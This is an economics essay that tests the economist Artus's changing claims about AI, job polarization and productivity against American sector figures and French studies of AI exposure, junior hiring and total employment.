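In 2015 Artus asked whether digital technology would help to recreate intermediate jobs or speed up their disappearance. He leaned towards the second answer without committing himself, writing that the technology could make the trend worse if it removed more intermediate jobs. His examples were skilled factory workers, transport and hotel staff, and middle managers in finance, audit and consulting. He didn't explain how or when computers would replace audit managers.

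In 2017 Artus counted AI as part of robotization. If AI works like a robot, his argument about factories should also apply to the other exposed sectors, which he takes to include finance, law and accounting. AI would raise productivity there, and the workers it displaced would move into home-market services. An accountant, for example, might become a delivery driver. This is an inference from his definition. It is also hard to reconcile with his 2015 warning that transport jobs were at risk, because by 2017 transport was one of the sectors taking in displaced workers.

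By September 2026 Artus had gone from treating AI as a kind of robot to calling it, with Gravet, a fourth factor of production alongside capital, labour and energy. They take the idea from a speech by the central banker Kevin Warsh at Jackson Hole. Firms buy AI by the token, a unit of about four characters of text that a model reads or writes, much as they buy electricity by the kilowatt-hour. American users now spend more than $100 billion a year on tokens.

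Artus and Gravet see AI as a clear complement to capital and energy, because using more of it takes more chips, data centres and electricity. Its relationship with labour depends on the sector. AI substitutes for workers where it does their tasks more efficiently, and complements them where it enriches their work. Where human work predominates, they think it has no notable effect on employment. They illustrate this with changes in American employment from June to August 2026. The last column of the table, which is not theirs, matches their sectors to Artus's 2015 categories.

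| US sector | Change in jobs | AI's effect on labour, according to Artus and Gravet | Closest group in Artus's 2015 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | −37,000 | Substitute | None |
| Finance | −20,000 | Substitute | Highly skilled |
| Goods production | +80,000 | Complement | Intermediate (manufacturing) |
| Professional services | +61,000 | Complement | Highly skilled |
| Education and health | +91,000 | No notable effect | None |

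Artus and Gravet expect more job losses where AI substitutes for workers and more job gains where it complements them, rather than an overall loss of jobs. Artus has also become more optimistic about productivity. In 2017 he thought robots held back the economy by pushing workers into less productive sectors. In 2026 he and Gravet argue that any extra growth from AI will raise labour productivity, and note that American output per hour has been accelerating since 2022.

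### What the American figures can show

The five changes add up to a gain of 175,000 jobs, which fits the forecast. But they don't show what AI contributed to any of them, which would require an estimate of how many people each sector would have employed without AI. A change in interest rates or a few large layoffs can also have a big effect on employment over three months. The classification doesn't follow from the figures either. Education and health grew the most, yet Artus and Gravet call AI's effect there negligible, while they treat growth in goods production as a sign that AI complements labour.

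Goods production includes construction as well as manufacturing. American investment in building data centres more than tripled between 2022 and the end of 2025, according to INSEE's *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026). Some of the new jobs may therefore come from building data centres rather than from AI enriching workers' tasks. An electrician who wires a data centre does much the same work as one who wires a hospital, and the extra demand for electricians will last only as long as the building boom.

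Construction workers also have little contact with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, a French Treasury paper by Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026), places construction and part of manufacturing among the industries least exposed to generative AI. Only 9% of French construction firms used AI in 2025. On that evidence, much of goods production is among the sectors that AI barely affects.

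The growth of professional services counts against Artus's 2015 warning, since the sector includes audit and consulting, but one summer's growth is a poor guide to AI's effect here too. According to INSEE, American employment in professional, scientific and technical services grew by 2.5% in 2023 and 0.3% in 2024, then fell by 0.2% in 2025. Judging by the 2025 figure alone, one would conclude that AI replaces labour in this sector. The sector also includes computer systems design, where employment fell by 1.2% in 2024 and 1.6% in 2025. AI may well be replacing people in that industry, although Artus presents the wider sector as an example of the opposite.

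Some of the job losses in the information sector may have little to do with AI doing people's work. Chopard and colleagues report that various observers think technology companies such as Meta and Google cut jobs partly to free up money for AI data centres. Job growth in education and health is also hard to interpret, because the sector covers surgeons and professors as well as care assistants. The added jobs could be at the top of the pay scale, the bottom or both.

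Artus classed finance as highly skilled in 2015, so if AI caused the job losses there, it has already eliminated highly skilled jobs, though he does not say so himself. But the same classification counts professional services as highly skilled, so the highly skilled group gained 41,000 jobs on balance. The intermediate group gained up to 80,000, whereas polarization would shrink the middle. The figures leave out retail, transport and the other low-skilled services he usually writes about, so they can't show whether AI is polarizing American employment.

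### Which jobs AI can reach

Axelle Arquié, an economist at the French research centre CEPII, gave a more direct reason to expect AI to affect skilled office workers. At an April 2026 hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Effets structurels prévisibles de l'intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l'emploi* (2026), she told French MPs that automation now mainly affects white-collar workers, who had previously escaped it. AI systems can do tasks that need reasoning and creativity because they learn complex statistical relationships, cope with some uncertainty and have a command of language.

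The standard account of polarization assumes that machines take over only work that follows explicit rules. AI can instead learn from examples, so its effects don't have to fall on middle-wage jobs. Manning raised this possibility in 2013.

Economists measure this reach as AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or help with. Published estimates of the share of jobs that are exposed range from 5% to 60%. Laure Baquero, a forecaster at Unedic, which manages French unemployment insurance, told the Assemblée nationale hearing that the estimates differ so much because researchers made different assumptions about what AI could do and classified occupations differently. She said some also allowed for laws or public attitudes that might keep AI out of certain work, such as medical diagnosis.

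Exposure to AI doesn't by itself predict job losses. In a ranking of French occupations that Chopard and colleagues reproduce, the economist Antonin Bergeaud places telemarketers among the people AI could most easily replace. Lawyers, architects and doctors are also exposed, but AI is more likely to complement them. In a study for OpenAI that Chopard and colleagues also cite, A. M. Richmond puts 18% of American jobs at higher risk of automation and expects another 24% to change markedly in content. Richmond expects AI to expand 12% of jobs and to have less effect on the remaining 46% in the short term.

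Chopard and colleagues give secretaries as another example of workers AI could replace. Office work is in the middle of the French pay scale and was already declining in Reshef and Toubal's data. AI could therefore continue to reduce the number of mid-paid jobs while also affecting highly paid ones. Artus's count by industry would not show this pattern.

Even within one occupation, the effect depends on what an employer uses AI for. In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found that French firms increased employment and sales after adopting AI. Occupations that other researchers had classed as replaceable by AI grew as well. Employment rose where firms used AI for IT security but fell where they used it for administrative processes. Simon Bunel told MPs that studies of this kind cover AI from before 2021, so they offer little evidence about today's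 systems.

The distinction may still matter, because administration is now one of French firms' main uses of AI. More than two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026, according to the Banque de France's *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (2026). Most had started with general-purpose tools, particularly for support work such as sales and administration.

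Employment also depends on demand, which Artus and Gravet leave out of their account. Suppose AI cuts the work needed for each design by 20% and the price falls by the same amount. If a 1% price cut raises sales by 1.5%, designers sell 30% more and total work rises by 4%, since 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. If it raises sales by only 0.5%, total work falls by 12%. Richmond estimates that demand is sensitive enough to price for employment to grow in graphic design and software development, but not in firefighting.

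Olivier Fayssat, one of the MPs at the hearing, gave an example of the less favourable case. He said a notary's office with ten clerks might soon need only one, but it would not then have ten times as many deeds to draw up. The clerks, whose work is closer to the middle of the scale, would lose their jobs, while the notary would stay because he or she is legally responsible for the deeds.

### What has happened to jobs so far

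Studies of past employment don't yet show that AI mainly eliminates middle-skill jobs. Chopard and colleagues compare seven studies that distinguish skill levels and find no consistent pattern. Only one, by Y. Huang, found losses confined to middle-skill jobs. It covers American regions from 2010 to 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Three other studies of older forms of AI found gains in highly skilled jobs and no change in low-skilled ones.

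The studies with data from after ChatGPT's release found less favourable outcomes for skilled workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger found losses at all three skill levels in the United States. In Britain, Teeselink found losses in more skilled jobs but not in the least skilled. Two studies are too few to establish a trend, but neither shows middle-skill jobs shrinking while highly skilled jobs do better, as the U-shaped pattern would require.

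Age has so far predicted AI's effect on employment better than skill has. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 16% relative to other workers after November 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell at firms using AI while senior employment held up, mainly because the firms hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, however, found no effect on employment.

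French figures resemble the American ones. INSEE found that between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, employment of people aged 15 to 29, excluding those on work-study programmes, fell by 7.4% in IT, 5.8% in publishing and 3.7% in head offices and management consulting. Payroll employment in the non-farm market sector as a whole fell by 0.7%. Total IT employment fell by 3.0% over two years. The loss of young workers subtracted 3.8 percentage points, while workers aged 30 to 54 added 1.4 points.

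INSEE warns against blaming AI alone. Employment was slowing across France, and these industries may be going through a temporary slump. Young people are also more likely to be on fixed-term contracts, so employers can cut their numbers quickly in a downturn. But employment in IT fell suddenly after 20 years of steady growth in the workforce. Output kept growing as employment fell, whereas a slump would normally have reduced output too.

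Consulting is the closest test of what Artus said in 2015. Total employment in French consulting has kept rising, and the job losses have been among young staff rather than the middle managers he named. One explanation is that junior consultants often do work that follows explicit rules, such as compiling data and preparing standard documents, while managers use judgement and deal with clients. If so, AI is replacing routine tasks within a highly skilled profession, and neither counting jobs by industry nor ranking occupations by pay would show this.

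A lasting fall in junior hiring would still frustrate educated young people, as Artus feared in 2015. But he blamed the loss of intermediate jobs, whereas these graduates would struggle to enter highly skilled ones. If firms stopped training beginners, they would also have trouble finding experienced staff later.

AI may simply affect middle managers later. Arquié told MPs that firms limit hiring first when a technology is immature, and that senior posts could follow if agentic AI, which carries out a series of tasks on its own, works as promised. She and her colleagues estimate that generative AI puts 3.8% of French work tasks at risk of automation now, and 16.3% within two to five years. The employment studies mostly end in 2025, and AI models have become much more capable since then, so their results are a weak guide to AI's future effects on jobs.

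### Whether jobs will move or disappear

Artus's forecast that AI won't destroy jobs overall agrees with most of the evidence so far. Chopard and colleagues list five recent studies of AI's effect on total employment. Three found no effect, one found no effect or a small gain in Europe, and one found a loss in Britain. Only 4.5% to 6.2% of the layoffs that American employers announced in 2025 were related to AI. Even that share may be too high, since 59% of American companies in one survey admitted citing AI to explain hiring freezes.

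One reason for the small effect is that many firms had barely started using AI. Lefebvre (2026), in *The Share of Enterprises Using Artificial Intelligence Tripled Between 2023 and 2025*, reports that 18% of French businesses used any form of AI in 2025, up eight percentage points in a year. The effect could still be large when most firms use more capable systems.

Other economists are more worried than Artus. More than 200 economists and researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, have signed a statement warning that AI could bring large-scale job losses, according to *Les économistes commencent à se rallier à l'idée que l'IA détruit*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com. Their statement warns of a risk, so it doesn't strictly contradict Artus's forecast. But he gives no reason why job gains should keep pace with losses if AI learns to do most office tasks.

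Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published three scenarios for the American economy in 2030, the most extreme of which adds 32% to GDP. Knowledge workers could face lower pay and high unemployment while manual workers gain, a reversal of the usual ranking, as Developpez.com reports in *Selon Anthropic, l'IA pourrait faire bondir le PIB US de 32 %*. Arquié cautioned MPs that technology companies have an interest in calling their products disruptive, though she thought the warnings were still useful.

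Shifts of jobs between sectors can also do economic harm even when the total number of jobs holds steady. A bank analyst can't easily take one of the new jobs in goods production. Baquero told the Assemblée nationale hearing that new jobs may require different skills, appear in different regions or arrive too late for the people who lost the old ones. Chopard and colleagues cite simulations for France by the economist L. Bocquet, in which the slow movement of workers between jobs reduced the economic benefits of widespread robot use by 40%.

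Artus and Gravet also see a problem in how the gains are shared. They write that American profits have grown very strongly while employees' purchasing power has stagnated. In 2015, Artus expected real wages to barely rise because productivity gains had almost vanished. Productivity is now accelerating in the United States but, by his account, wages are still flat, so weak productivity can no longer explain the stagnation there. AI may be part of the reason, but he and Gravet do not separate its effect from other causes of high profits.
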